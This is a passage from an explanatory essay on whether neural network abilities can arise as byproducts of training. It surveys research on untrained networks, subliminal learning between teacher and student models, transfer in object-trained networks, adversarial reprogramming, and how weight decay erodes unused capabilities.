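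It is risky to predict from the metabolic studies that larger language models will have more byproducts, because chemistry fixes which reactions connect in a cell. Any cell with the right enzymes can turn fructose into the same products as glucose. In a neural network, training determines which tasks share machinery, and tasks that look closely related sometimes end up with separate machinery, as in the codebook experiments of Lampinen and colleagues.

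Developers act as a second selector, rather like animal breeders. If they notice an unexpected ability and train the next version on examples of it, the ability gains a training function, and further training can refine it, as selection refined feathers for flight. Developers also choose which of several trained models to release. If they pick the one with the best score on a programming test, they select it for programming, but its other abilities are released too. A capability that developers notice is therefore less likely to *remain* functionless. Its origin is also harder to discover, because a researcher who finds that the final stage of training rewarded it may wrongly conclude that it arose there.

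### Consciousness

Some people argue that AI systems will not become conscious because they lack the problem that consciousness evolved to solve. The neuroscientist Anil Seth ties consciousness to regulating a living body, in which feelings such as hunger and pain help an animal stay alive. A language model has no body to regulate, and its loss does not depend on its survival. If consciousness requires complex machinery that is useful only for regulating a body, training is very unlikely to build it. However, nobody has established what consciousness is for, or that it has only one function. The argument also leaves out the possibility that consciousness is a byproduct of some ability that training does reward, and it is incomplete until someone rules that out.

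Others use evolution to argue that AI systems could become conscious. According to Bernard Baars's global workspace theory, consciousness makes information available to many parts of the mind at once, which helps an animal deal with new situations. Training on varied tasks might favor the same arrangement in a network, in which case consciousness would help the network perform them. Alternatively, consciousness may have no function, even in animals. Thomas Huxley suggested in 1874 that it has no more influence on the body than a steam whistle has on a locomotive. If so, it is a byproduct of what brains do, and a network that did something similar might have it too. But a network can do the same job as a brain in a different way, and the byproduct may depend on how the job is done. For example, bones are white because of their calcium, but a steel beam can carry the same weight without being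 white.

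## How much a network can do before any training

A network with random parameters has not been trained to lower a loss, so none of its abilities has a training function. If it already has an ability, finding the same ability after training is not enough to show that training produced it. Researchers can also use random networks to test the calculation that suggested complex mechanisms were very unlikely to arise by chance.

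An untrained language model does nothing useful by itself, since it gives nearly the same probability to every token. The interesting results come from examining the internals of random networks, or from testing how much they can do with a small addition.

### Units that prefer faces

Baek, Song and colleagues searched an untrained network for units that respond selectively to faces (*Face detection in untrained deep neural networks*, 2021). They used AlexNet, an image-classification network with five convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the image. A unit is one filter at one position, so the fifth layer, with 256 filters at 13 × 13 positions, has 43,264 units. The researchers set all the filters at random and showed the network 200 greyscale pictures from each of six categories (faces, hands, horns, flowers, chairs and scrambled faces), matched for brightness, contrast,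 size and position. They called a unit face-selective if it responded more strongly to faces than to any other category, with P below 0.001. Across 100 random networks, the fifth layer contained 250 such units on average, with a standard deviation of 63.

With 43,264 units and a threshold of 0.001, about 43 units would pass a single comparison by chance if none responded differently to faces. The number passing the full test by chance should be lower, because half of the chance differences would go in the wrong direction and a unit had to respond more to faces than to five other categories. The tests are not independent, since units share filters and receive input from overlapping parts of the image, so the number of chance passes could vary more between networks. But this variation would average out over 100 networks, and the average number of units that passed was still almost six times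 43.

The units also responded more strongly to faces than to objects when tested with four new sets of faces, including computer-generated ones, which would not happen if their preference were due to luck. They responded more to intact faces than to scrambled faces or "texforms", which keep the texture of a face but destroy its layout. The texforms are the better control, because the researchers had already used scrambled faces to pick the units. Face-selective units were almost absent from the first two layers, so the preference seems to require several rounds of filtering.

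A unit may prefer faces without being specialized for them. Each random filter responds to some arbitrary arrangement of light and dark, and a face seen from the front is a simple arrangement that differs clearly from most objects. In one of Baek and colleagues' analyses, 465 units preferred faces and 772 preferred horns. They found selective units for only 39 of the 1,000 categories in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Categories had more selective units when the layer's responses to their pictures formed a tighter cluster.

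*Invariance of object detection in untrained deep neural networks* (Cheon, Baek and Paik, 2022) found the same pattern with nine kinds of furniture and household objects. Random networks had an average of 565 units that preferred toilets, 339 that preferred sofas and 294 that preferred monitors, but only about 32 for each of the other six categories, such as beds and desks. Many toilet units kept their preference when the researchers rotated the toilet, over a wider range of angles than the similarity of the pictures alone would explain. This study comes from the same laboratory as the first, so it is more an extension of the result than an independent replication.

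### What the classifier adds

Baek and colleagues tested whether the face units were useful by training a support vector machine, a simple kind of classifier, on the fifth layer's responses to 40 faces and 40 other pictures. On new pictures, the classifier did nearly as well with 465 face units as with all 43,264 units.

As with any trained probe, the ability belongs to the network and the classifier together. The researchers used labels twice, once to choose the units and once to train the classifier. A classifier trained on units that responded most to hands, horns, flowers or chairs detected faces about as well as one trained on the face units, presumably because, with so few categories, a picture that excites none of those units is probably a face. A classifier trained on units with no preferred category failed.

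The random layers do make classification easier. Cheon and colleagues found that their pictures clustered by category in the fifth layer's responses but not as raw pixels. Engineers have long used this effect in reservoir computing, where they leave a random network untrained and train only a readout.

Later training changed the face units. When Baek and colleagues trained the networks on ImageNet, which contains faces but has no category for them, the units became less selective, probably in part because the network uses the same filters to recognise other things. When the researchers added a category for faces, the units became more selective and detection improved, although there were fewer face units than in the untrained networks.

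### Units tuned to numbers

In 2021, Gwangsu Kim and colleagues in the same laboratory reported that some units in untrained networks respond most to a particular number of dots. *Emergence of Emotion Selectivity in Deep Neural Networks* explains that this tuning can come from adding together the activity of units that respond more as the number of dots increases and units that respond less.

Two simple inputs are enough to make a unit respond most strongly to a particular number of dots. Suppose one unit's activity is 0, 1, 2, 2, 2 as the number of dots increases from zero to four, and another's is 2, 2, 2, 1, 0. Their sum is 2, 3, 4, 3, 2. A third unit that receives this sum and responds only to the part above 2 has activity 0, 1, 2, 1, 0, so it responds most strongly to two dots. Random connections will produce many such combinations if units whose activity rises with the number of dots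 and units whose activity falls are both common.

In an early version of this work, an abstract for the *29th Annual Computational Neuroscience Meeting* (2020), the researchers made their "untrained" network by shuffling a trained network's weights. Shuffling destroys the arrangement that training produced but keeps the overall distribution of weights, which training also shaped.

Nasr and Nieder (2021), in *Spontaneous representation of numerosity zero in a deep neural network*, provide a check from another laboratory, with a different network. Before any training, 16.91% of the 37,632 units in the network's last convolutional layer were selective for number, compared with 10.47% after training on object recognition. At their threshold of P < 0.01, chance would account for about 1%.

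The untrained units were of lower quality, however. They mostly responded most strongly to the extremes of the range, so many of them may only have tracked how much was in the picture, and a third responded most strongly to no dots at all. Their average responses were also about eight times as variable. The test may have overcounted them, because a unit had to respond to the number of dots without responding significantly to the style of the picture, and noisy units can pass the second requirement more easily.

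Xi Zhang and Xiaolin Wu objected in 2020 to an earlier report of number units in a network trained on objects. They argued that the researchers had used too few pictures for so many units, and that the same analysis would find number units in any random network. The analysis does find them in random networks, and the disagreement is over whether this discredits the method or shows that a rough sense of number needs no training. Chance alone can't explain how many of these units there are. But a unit that passes a statistical test may still be of little use for telling three dots from four, and finding such units in a trained network is poor evidence that training produced them.

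### Transformers with random layers

A preference for faces or for two dots is a response to a pattern. In *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, Zhong and Andreas (2024) asked whether random networks can also carry out procedures. In a transformer, embeddings represent each token and its position as lists of numbers, the layers transform these lists, and a final "unembedding" turns the result into a prediction. Zhong and Andreas trained the embeddings and the unembedding but froze the two layers in between at their random starting values. The width in the table is the length of each list.

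| Task | Random layers, width 1,024 | Random layers, width 16 | Fully trained, width 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add two numbers and take the remainder after dividing by 199 | 100% | 1.3% | 97.2% |
| Find the value that followed a given marker earlier in the input | 100% | 7.5% | 12.0% |
| Add two ten-digit numbers | 100% | 26.6% | 67.5% |
| Decide whether parentheses balance | 100% | 87.3% | 100% |

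The parentheses result is the least impressive, because a simplified transformer that added up its inputs instead of using attention scored 97.3%. On ten-digit addition it scored only 26.4%, and a fully trained LSTM, an older kind of network for sequences, scored 53.0%.

The trained embeddings could not have stored the answers to the ten-digit sums. There are about 8 × 10¹⁹ possible pairs of ten-digit numbers, and training used ten million of them. Zhong and Andreas trained about 104,000 parameters for this task, or 0.4% of the total. The network must have been computing the sums using mostly random parameters.

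Zhong and Andreas call their explanation "subspace selection". Suppose a random layer turns the activations (x, y, z) into (2x − y, y + 3z, x − z). If the embedding puts a number t in the first place, as (t, 0, 0), the first output is 2t, so the layer doubles t. If the embedding puts t in the last place, as (0, 0, t), the second output is 3t, so the same layer triples t, though nobody built it to do either. With 1,024 places and several non-linear steps, there are far more ways to feed information in and read it out, and training can search for one that gives the right answers.

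The search should confine the activations to a small part of the available space, and to some extent it did. In the network that added modulo 199, ten directions accounted for 73% of the variation in the embeddings and 45% after the second layer, compared with about 1% if the variation had been spread evenly. The ten most variable single units accounted for only about 3%, so the computation was not confined to a few units. On the marker task, however, the activations after the second layer were less concentrated in the random network than in a fully trained one.

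Subspace selection also implies that random layers should fail at anything that needs many dimensions at once. When Zhong and Andreas trained the embeddings of a random transformer to imitate other small random transformers, its errors rose sharply as the target's width increased from 12 to 16 to 32.

The network with random layers also failed at memorising. Zhong and Andreas made up 262,144 pairs of numbers and assigned each pair an arbitrary third number. A fully trained network of width 128 memorised 80.5% of them, while one with random layers memorised 4.5%. The network with random layers had fewer parameters to train, but it also stored less in each, 0.41 bits compared with 2.88 in the fully trained network.

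Language requires both procedures and memory, and random layers did poorly at it. On simple children's stories, a random transformer of width 512 reached a loss of 2.64, compared with 1.35 for the best fully trained models. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of about 7% and 26% for the right token. A fully trained network of width 32, with a fourteenth as many trainable parameters, did about as well as the random transformer. The random transformer's stories were mostly grammatical and stayed on topic, but made little sense. In one, a boy's tower falls down, then the boy falls and hurts his knee, and the plot becomes incoherent.

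### Prompting a random transformer

Hsu and Lai (2026) prove in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* that an untrained transformer with one attention layer and entirely random weights can approximate a wide range of functions, given the right prompt. The prompt is "soft", meaning it consists of freely chosen lists of numbers rather than words that a user could type.

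Each token of the prompt encodes one sample of the function: a point xᵢ and the function's value there, yᵢ. When the network receives a new point x, its output is close to

f̂(x) = Σ yᵢ exp(−|x − xᵢ|²/2h²) / Σ exp(−|x − xᵢ|²/2h²),

an average of the sampled values in which nearby samples count most. The constant h sets how near a sample has to be to count for much. Statisticians have used this estimator since the 1960s. An attention layer is well suited to it, because attention already compares the current token with the others and averages them with exponential weights. The random weights scramble the comparison, and the prompt has to undo the scrambling. For points on a sphere in three dimensions, that means solving five linear equations for each token, with as many unknowns as the network is wide. Random weights make the equations solvable with probability 1, but whoever solves them has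 to know the weights.

The theorem assumes that the function does not change too abruptly, that its inputs lie on a smooth, bounded surface, and that the samples are spread uniformly over that surface with limited noise. For a prompt of n tokens, the average squared error then shrinks, apart from logarithmic factors, in proportion to

n^(−2α/(2α + d)),

where d is the dimension of the surface and α, which is at most 1, measures how smooth the function is. For α = 1 and d = 2, the error falls as n^(−1/2), so halving it takes four times as many tokens. With d = 10, halving it takes 64 times as many, and cutting it to a tenth takes a million times as many. No estimator can do much better from noisy samples, so this is not a weakness of random networks in particular. But it rules out the method for functions of many variables unless they have some simpler structure.

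In Hsu and Lai's experiments on a sphere, the calculated prompts did almost exactly as well as the estimator. When they instead tried to learn a prompt for the fully random network by gradient descent, they got nothing useful, almost certainly because the random weights made the numbers inside the network too large. So although the theorem proves that a good prompt exists and gives a way to calculate it, ordinary training may not find it. The theorem also covers a much simpler network than a language model, with only one attention layer and no feedforward layers.

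### Whether choosing the inputs is a kind of training

One objection is that these networks are not really untrained, because somebody trained the embeddings, fitted the classifier or calculated the prompt, and so selected the ability from outside.

The objection is strongest against the theorem. The prompt contains a table of the function's values, so all the knowledge of the function comes from the person who wrote the prompt. The random network only compares and averages, which any attention layer does by design. The objection is weaker against the ten-digit sums, because the trained parameters were too few to store the answers. Gradient descent selected the ability to add, so that ability has a training function, but the loss never shaped the layers that did much of the computation.

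Research on "lottery tickets" raises the same problem. Zhong and Andreas trace the idea to Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin, who found in 2018 that a large random network contains small subnetworks that can match the whole network's performance when trained alone. Other researchers then found subnetworks that perform comparably to a trained network with their weights still at their random values, just by deleting the other connections. But they used the task to choose which subnetwork to keep, and that choice can substitute for training the weights because even a network with only 1,000 connections has 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰¹, possible subnetworks.

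The calculation about chance therefore needs amending. It gave the odds that one mechanism would be in place and connected to the input and output with nothing guiding it, and those odds remain poor. A wide random network is far more likely to contain *some* usable route to a simple computation, but something has to search for that route. Ordinary training searches only for routes that lower its own loss. A capability that training didn't reward could still gain the use of random components this way if it happened to need the same embeddings and outputs as a rewarded one, though none of these experiments shows that happening.

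In random networks, researchers have found short computations that work once someone supplies a suitable input and a way to read the answer, as well as preferences for simple patterns. Neither is as elaborate as a report on altered activations. Naming an injected concept also requires knowing what words mean, which an untrained network has not learned.

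## Whether training on one task produces abilities at another

An experimenter who controls everything a network trains on can show that training never rewarded a particular ability. Some of the clearest experiments of this kind study subliminal learning, in which one network acquires an ability by imitating another network's outputs, even though those outputs seem unrelated to the ability. Alex Cloud and colleagues first described the effect in 2025, using language models and a small network that classifies handwritten digits.

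### Learning digits from noise

The digit network has one output for each of the ten digits and three extra outputs with no meaning. One copy, the teacher, learns to classify digits. Its loss does not include the extra outputs, which change only because they depend on the same layers as the digit outputs. A second copy, the student, starts from the same random weights as the teacher did and learns to reproduce the teacher's extra outputs on images of random noise. It never trains on digit images, labels or the teacher's digit outputs. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), describing the original experiment, reports that the student still classifies over 50% of real digits correctly, compared with the 10% expected from guessing.

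Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, repeated the experiment 100 times with different random numbers. The students averaged 55.3%, with individual scores from 26% to 76%. Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, used a network with a single hidden layer and ran several controls:

| Student | Accuracy on digits |
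|---|---|
| Same starting weights as the teacher | 75.2% |
| Different starting weights | 9.5% |
| No training | 8.4% |
| Same starting weights, shared layers frozen | 8.4% |
| Same starting weights, only shared layers trained | 73.1% |

The student acquires the ability through the layers that both sets of outputs share, and only if it has the same initial parameters as the teacher.

The two-weight model that learned to add shows how this can happen. Suppose it has an extra output, w₁x₁ − w₂x₂, besides its usual output, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. A teacher model learns to add, which brings both weights to 1, so its extra output becomes x₁ − x₂. A student model that learns to match this extra output on random inputs also ends up with both weights at 1, so it can add. Now suppose the student has different fixed connections, which make its extra output 2w₁x₁ − w₂x₂. To match the teacher, it needs w₁ = ½ and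 w₂ = 1, and its usual output for 1 + 1 is then 1.5.

### The one-step theorem

Cloud and colleagues proved that the effect has to occur under certain conditions. Let θ₀ be the shared starting parameters and L the loss on digits. The teacher takes one small gradient step, Δ_T = −ε∇L(θ₀). Let J be the matrix of rates at which the extra outputs on the noise images change as each parameter changes. The teacher's step changes those outputs by about JΔ_T. If the student's loss is half the squared difference between its extra outputs and the teacher's, its own first step is Δ_S = ηJᵀJΔ_T. To first order, this changes the student's loss on digits by

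∇L · Δ_S = −(1/ε) Δ_T · Δ_S = −(η/ε) |JΔ_T|².

A square cannot be negative, so the student's loss on digits falls unless the teacher's step left the extra outputs on the noise images unchanged, in which case the student has nothing to learn.

The proof requires the same starting weights, small steps and a suitable loss, such as squared error. If the starting weights differ, the two networks' extra outputs differ mainly because of their random starts, and J is a different matrix for each network. The result is then no longer a square and can have either sign.

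The theorem also covers only one step, whereas Kitkana and Arora trained their students for about 300. They measured how closely the gradient of the student's own loss aligned with that of the digit loss throughout training. The alignment was positive on 78% of steps but very weak, averaging 0.0075 out of a possible 1. To test whether it mattered, they removed from each step the part that would have lowered the digit loss. Accuracy fell to 10.1%, while the curve of the student's own loss looked unchanged.

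This comes close to the removal test. Two groups of students matched the teacher's extra outputs about equally well, but only one group could classify digits, so the ability did little or nothing to lower the students' loss.

### Whether the teacher supplies a hidden reward

A sceptic could object that matching the teacher's outputs indirectly rewards the student for classifying digits. The outputs do contain a lot of information about the teacher. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026), which repeats the experiment with ordinary and quantum models, describes the outputs on noise as "a rich fingerprint of the teacher state". In Kitkana and Arora's version, each of 60,000 noise images came with three probabilities that add up to one, so the student received 120,000 independent numbers describing a network with about 270,000 parameters. Li and colleagues found that accuracy rose sharply as they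 increased the number of extra outputs from one, then levelled off between five and ten. Noise also worked better than real images of digits, perhaps because it varies in more ways and so reveals more of what changed in the teacher.

But unlike the translations in PaLM's training data, which can teach any capable model to translate, the teacher's outputs taught nothing about digits to a student with different starting weights. They help only a network in which matching them happens to require the same internal changes as recognizing digits.

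In *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*, Madl (2026) trained teachers on scrambled labels, so they learned to give each digit the wrong name. Their students learned the same wrong names, so what a student learns depends on what training rewarded in the teacher, not just on noise and the network's architecture.

Madl could also predict how well a student would do before training it, using the angle between the student's first step and the teacher's total change. Madl had expected little transfer from finely detailed noise, but the calculation predicted 81.5% accuracy and the student scored 82.5%. This answers part of the objection that "byproduct" is only a label applied afterwards.

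The student acquires digit recognition as a byproduct, but from a teacher whose training rewarded it. The experiment shows that shared parameters can carry a substantial ability into a network whose own loss does not reward it. It is much weaker evidence about how often new abilities arise without such a teacher. The square in the theorem appears only because the student's targets come from a network that has already moved towards the ability. With ordinary training data, the gradients for the task and the ability may just as well conflict.

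### Subliminal learning of skills in language models

Most research on subliminal learning in language models concerns preferences, such as a liking for owls. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, tested skills instead, using a version of Qwen with 35 billion parameters. They invented a task that no web page could contain, in which the model had to predict the four outputs of a small random network from its four inputs. A teacher model learned the task from 50,000 examples. It then continued lists of words and answered unrelated instructions, and the researchers removed any output containing digits or words that appeared in the task's prompt.

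A student trained to match the teacher's probabilities for its 32 most likely next tokens explained 38% of the variation in the random network's outputs, compared with 92% for the teacher and 27% for the best linear formula. The student had therefore learned a little about the network beyond a linear approximation. The effect was weaker with two other random networks. When the student trained on the teacher's words alone, without the probabilities, it explained none of the variation, but all its answers had the required form of four whole numbers, up from 0.1% before training.

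A skill that the model already had in a weak form transferred more easily. Qwen correctly counted the occurrences of a letter in a list of words 27.3% of the time. A student trained only on the text of a good letter-counting teacher's answers to unrelated instructions reached 44.1%. In another version of the experiment, which trained only the attention layers, the student reached 59.8%. A control student trained on the original model's answers scored 26.6%, so extra practice at following instructions does not explain the improvement.

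Identical starting weights matter less for passing on preferences between language models than for passing on digit recognition in the small network. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained students on number sequences from teachers that favoured a particular animal. When teacher and student came from the same Pythia model, 97% of students gave the animal a higher probability than any control student did, and the typical increase among those students was 35.3 percentage points. When they came from models that had different starting weights and had read their training data in a different order, 19% of students did so, with a typical increase of 0.8 percentage points. When students were trained to match the teacher's probabilities directly, sharing a model gave no consistent advantage.

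Pre-training on similar text may give different models enough common structure for a preference to pass between them. But preferences may also pass in a simpler way than skills do. In Pythia, random sequences that copied only how often the teacher used each number still produced 40 to 92% of the effect. Much of the effect therefore did not depend on the student learning patterns in the sequences. A new skill may not pass between unrelated models in this way.

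*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) reports that the transfer of preferences weakened or disappeared when, after fine-tuning, researchers changed or removed the standing instructions at the start of the prompt. LoRA trains a small addition to a model instead of all its parameters. Tang and colleagues also found transfer when they trained all the parameters, so LoRA is not necessary for it. But an effect that depends on matching prompts is less robust than the digit experiment suggests.

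### Numbers, emotions and faces in networks trained on objects

In 2019, Khaled Nasr, Pooja Viswanathan and Andreas Nieder reported that a network trained to recognise objects contained units that responded most strongly to a particular number of dots, although nobody had trained it to count. To test whether these units carried enough information to support a task, Nasr and Nieder later showed the network pairs of pictures with up to four dots each and trained a classifier on the units' activity to decide whether the two numbers matched. The classifier was right 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It did equally well when the researchers held the total area, density and brightness constant, or varied the dots' shapes.

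Silencing the units that responded most strongly to empty pictures specifically impaired the recognition of zero, so the classifier that the researchers had added depended on those units. To find out whether the units also had a training function, an experimenter would have to silence them and test whether the network became worse at recognising objects.

It is also unclear how much training on objects contributed, since the same network had more number units before training, though noisier ones. *An emergentist perspective on the origin of number sense* (Zorzi and Testolin, 2018) measured the contribution of training in another kind of network. Its first layer had hand-built filters that detected small spots, and its second layer started out random. Before that layer was trained, a trained readout could tell which of two sets of objects was larger, with a Weber fraction (the smallest proportional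 difference it can distinguish) of about 0.35. After the second layer learned to model pictures of such sets without labels, the fraction fell to 0.20. This improvement may not be a byproduct, because knowing how many objects there are could help a network model the picture.

Training on objects had a clearer effect on how a network responds to emotion. *Emergence of Emotion Selectivity in Deep Neural Networks* tested VGG-16, an image classifier, on two collections of pictures that people had rated as pleasant, neutral or unpleasant. Some filters responded most to the same kind of picture in both collections. The trained network had more of these filters in its later layers than a copy with random weights. The researchers then replaced the network's output layer with one trained to recognise each kind of picture. They scored the new classifier by F1, which combines the share of relevant pictures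 a classifier finds with the share of its positive answers that are right, on a scale from 0 to 1.

The F1 score for unpleasant pictures in one collection was 0.62. Silencing the filters that responded preferentially to such pictures lowered it to as little as 0.13, depending on the layer, while silencing the same number of random filters made almost no difference. But a classifier's F1 score can also be close to zero because it almost never labels a picture "unpleasant", and silencing the filters that contribute to that label would tend to have this effect. A stronger test would be to train a new output layer after silencing the filters, to see whether the rest of the network still held the information.

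The emotional content of a picture also correlates with the objects in it. A picture of a snake or a gun is more likely to be unpleasant than a picture of a puppy, so a network that distinguishes these objects already has much of the information needed to tell unpleasant pictures from pleasant ones. This makes the ability to recognise emotion less surprising, but it doesn't mean that training rewarded it, because the network could sort snakes from puppies perfectly without classifying either as unpleasant.

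Object-trained networks do even better with faces when given the same kind of help. In *Face processing emerges from object-trained convolutional neural networks*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2024) took five such networks, froze all but the last layer, and trained that layer on about 12,900 faces and 12,700 objects. All five networks then distinguished new faces from objects with more than 97% accuracy. They also classified 13 to 20% of face-like objects as faces, compared with 5 to 7% of ordinary objects, and did 5 to 8 percentage points worse when faces were upside down.

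The inversion effect may partly come from the new layer, which the researchers trained on ordinary photographs, where most faces are upright. Earlier training may also have included faces. ImageNet's creators blurred the faces in its images in 2021, and Zhao and colleagues treat their networks as if they had been trained on the blurred version. The main results persisted in networks trained on a different image collection with the animals removed, so animal faces, at least, do not explain them.

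### Changing the task through the input

All these experiments on objects attach a new output to the network. In 2018, Gamaleldin Elsayed, Ian Goodfellow and Jascha Sohl-Dickstein showed that a network can be made to perform a new task by changing only its input, a method they called adversarial reprogramming. They placed a small picture of a handwritten digit in the middle of a large frame of coloured noise and fed it to a network trained on ImageNet. They arbitrarily assigned one of the network's existing labels to each digit, such as "tench" for one digit and "goldfish" for another. Then they adjusted the frame by gradient descent, without changing the network, until its answers matched the assigned labels.

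With the right frame, ImageNet classifiers identified about 95% or more of new digits. They also counted small squares almost perfectly and sorted pictures from CIFAR-10, a standard test, into ten categories with roughly 60 to 70% accuracy. The frame is the same for every digit, so the network itself has to distinguish a 3 from an 8. The frame only steers the network's existing computations towards the answers in the key.

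Most of the same architectures did far worse with random weights, usually scoring below 50% on digits. This suggests that training on photographs had built something useful for the new tasks. But one random network reached over 90%, and Elsayed and colleagues suggested that the others might have failed only because their random weights were badly scaled. Hsu and Lai had a similar problem learning prompts for random transformers. The comparison therefore shows that trained networks are easier to reprogram, but not that untrained networks lack the ability.

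Reprogramming also does not show that an ImageNet classifier can read digits unaided. The frame around a 28-by-28-pixel digit in a 299-by-299-pixel picture contains about 266,000 adjustable numbers, which the researchers set using labelled digits. The capability belongs to the network, frame and key together. As in random transformers with trained embeddings, the researchers used an outside search to find a use for computations that were already in the network.

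### When training weakens what a task does not need

Training can suppress information that a task does not need, which limits byproducts of this kind. Katherine Hermann and Andrew Lampinen tested this in 2020 with artificial pictures in which shape, texture and colour varied independently. They trained image networks to classify the pictures by one of these properties, then trained linear readouts for all three. Training strengthened the property that the task needed, while the others became harder to read out than in the untrained network but did not disappear.

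When two properties predicted the label equally well, the networks favoured the one that was easier to read from the untrained network. Sometimes an easy property that predicted the label only fairly well even suppressed a harder one that predicted it better. Training can therefore weaken a property that would have been useful for the task, and which byproducts survive depends partly on the network's random starting state.

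These results seem to conflict with those on emotion, where training on objects made an unneeded property easier to read. They probably differ because Hermann and Lampinen made their properties independent. Shape did not predict colour in their pictures, whereas the presence of a snake is a good predictor of whether people will find a picture unpleasant. Training can therefore strengthen a property it never rewards if that property is correlated with distinctions it does reward. Without such a correlation, the information will at best fade slowly. Ravichander and colleagues saw it survive in networks with spare capacity, such as the one that still registered the irrelevant letter c.

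### Seeing after reading

In a more distant case from 2025, Junlin Han and colleagues trained many language models on different mixtures of text alone. They then connected the models to a vision encoder, a separate network that turns pictures into lists of numbers, and trained the combination on pictures with text. Because they kept this later training the same, they could trace differences in the final visual abilities to the text used in the first stage.

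Han and colleagues distinguished between perceiving what is in a picture and reasoning about it. Text rich in reasoning, such as computer code, mathematics and academic writing, improved visual reasoning the most. Perception depended more on the vision encoder and the later training on pictures, and was less clearly linked to any particular kind of text. Descriptions of the visual world helped, but adding more soon made little difference.

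Training on text rewarded the models for the reasoning needed to answer questions about a picture, and probably for knowing what things look like, since both help to predict text. It did not reward them for answering such questions, so the ability to use these skills on pictures is a byproduct. This case needs more outside help than any other here, because a language model cannot receive a picture until researchers add an encoder and train the connection between the two.

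Language models can write programs that draw simple scenes. In 2024, Pratyusha Sharma and colleagues used pictures made this way to train a vision network that could then recognise things in real photographs. Training must have rewarded part of this drawing ability directly, because web text contains many drawing programs with comments that describe the result.

### Which byproducts are likely

The cases differ most in how much the researchers had to add before the ability appeared:

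| Ability | What training rewarded | What researchers added | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying digits | Matching a teacher's extra outputs on noise | Nothing | 55%, against 10% for guessing |
| Counting letters | Imitating a teacher's unrelated answers | An ordinary question | 60%, up from 27% |
| Matching numbers of dots | Recognising objects | A trained classifier | 80%, against 50% for guessing |
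| Distinguishing faces from objects | Recognising objects | A new last layer | Over 97%, against about 50% for guessing |
| Classifying digits by reprogramming | Recognising objects | A trained frame and a key | About 95% or more, against 10% for guessing |
| Reasoning about pictures | Predicting text | A vision encoder and further training | Better after text rich in reasoning |

The most likely byproduct of training is a distinction that the network already makes, or nearly makes, for its own task. Faces differ from other objects in many of the ways that objects differ from one another, so a network trained to classify objects needs only a new last layer to separate faces from other objects. Such byproducts are probably very common, since a network that makes a thousand distinctions can support many combinations of them. But they don't appear in the network's output until someone adds a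 readout, such as a new last layer, and for some of them a network with random weights does nearly as well.

A general skill also seems likely to transfer to a new kind of input, provided that something translates the input into a form the skill can use. Tasks that seem very different, such as reading mathematics and interpreting a chart, may require much the same reasoning once an encoder has converted the image into such a form.

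In these experiments, a finished ability appeared much less often in the network's own outputs. The two clear cases, digits and letter counting, both depended on a teacher whose training had rewarded the ability. The networks trained only on objects could not report the number of dots in a picture, because their outputs were names of objects. Language models don't have this limit, since they can express almost anything in words.

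## Whether unused capabilities last

A capability that appears as a byproduct may not survive the rest of training, which often continues long afterward. According to the zero-gradient argument, plain gradient descent would leave an unused capability unchanged if the capability had its own parameters. But developers usually add a rule that shrinks every parameter slightly at each step, which works against unused capabilities much as the energy needed for sight worked against the eyes of cavefish. New learning can also change the parameters that a capability shares with other skills.

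### How weight decay works

Weight decay, as engineers call the shrinking rule, adds a penalty of (λ/2)|θ|² to the loss, where |θ|² is the sum of the squares of all the parameters and λ sets the strength of the penalty. A gradient step on a single weight w then becomes

w ← (1 − ηλ)w − η ∂L/∂w,

where ∂L/∂w is the slope of the original loss. If the loss ignores w, the last term is zero and each step just multiplies w by (1 − ηλ). With η = 3 × 10⁻⁴ and λ = 0.1, that factor is 0.99997. The weight falls to half its size after about 23,000 steps, and about 5% of it remains after 100,000. A mechanism that passes a signal through three such weights in turn fades much faster, because its output depends on their product, which falls to about 0.01%.

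Without weight decay, the small model w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + c·x₁x₂ ends up computing exclusive-or if c starts at −2, because its training examples do not affect c. With weight decay, c shrinks to −0.1 after 100,000 steps, and the model can no longer compute exclusive-or. Weight decay also shrinks w₁ and w₂, but the loss pushes them back up, and at λ = 0.1 the two effects balance when each weight is about 0.91. The model then outputs 1.7 for 1 + 1, and this output approaches 1.8 as c approaches 0. Training never rewarded the model for adding 1 and 1 either, but this ability lasts, slightly weakened, because it relies on w₁ and w₂, which the model uses to fit its training examples.

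Normalisation layers can cancel the shrinking. They rescale a group of activations to a standard size, so if all the weights feeding into such a layer shrink to 5% of their size, the layer's output stays the same. *L2 Regularization versus Batch and Weight Normalization* (2017) concludes that weight decay has no regularising effect of its own in these networks and mainly changes the effective learning rate, since a step of a given size changes small weights proportionally more than large ones. For plain gradient descent, *Rotational Equilibrium* (2023) gives this effective rate as η/|w|², so shrinking the weights to 5% of their size would make the rate 400 times as high. Weight decay can therefore make a normalised layer easier to overwrite even when it does not weaken the layer's output.

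This protection applies only when all the weights shrink together. In a language model, a normalisation layer usually rescales the summed outputs of many components. If one unused component's weights shrink while the loss maintains the other components' weights, the unused component's share of the sum still falls.

### Memorised sums

The clearest example of training removing machinery comes from small networks that learn arithmetic. Alethea Power and colleagues found that such a network can memorise its training examples, get almost everything else wrong for a long time, and then suddenly get nearly everything right, which they called grokking. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues worked out what happens inside the network.

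Their network had to add two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after dividing by 113, so 100 + 50 gives 37. They trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs for 40,000 epochs, or passes through the training data, with a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 1. The network eventually learned to treat each number as an angle and add the angles, just as moving a clock's hour hand five hours past ten brings it to three. It did this at five frequencies at once and combined the results.

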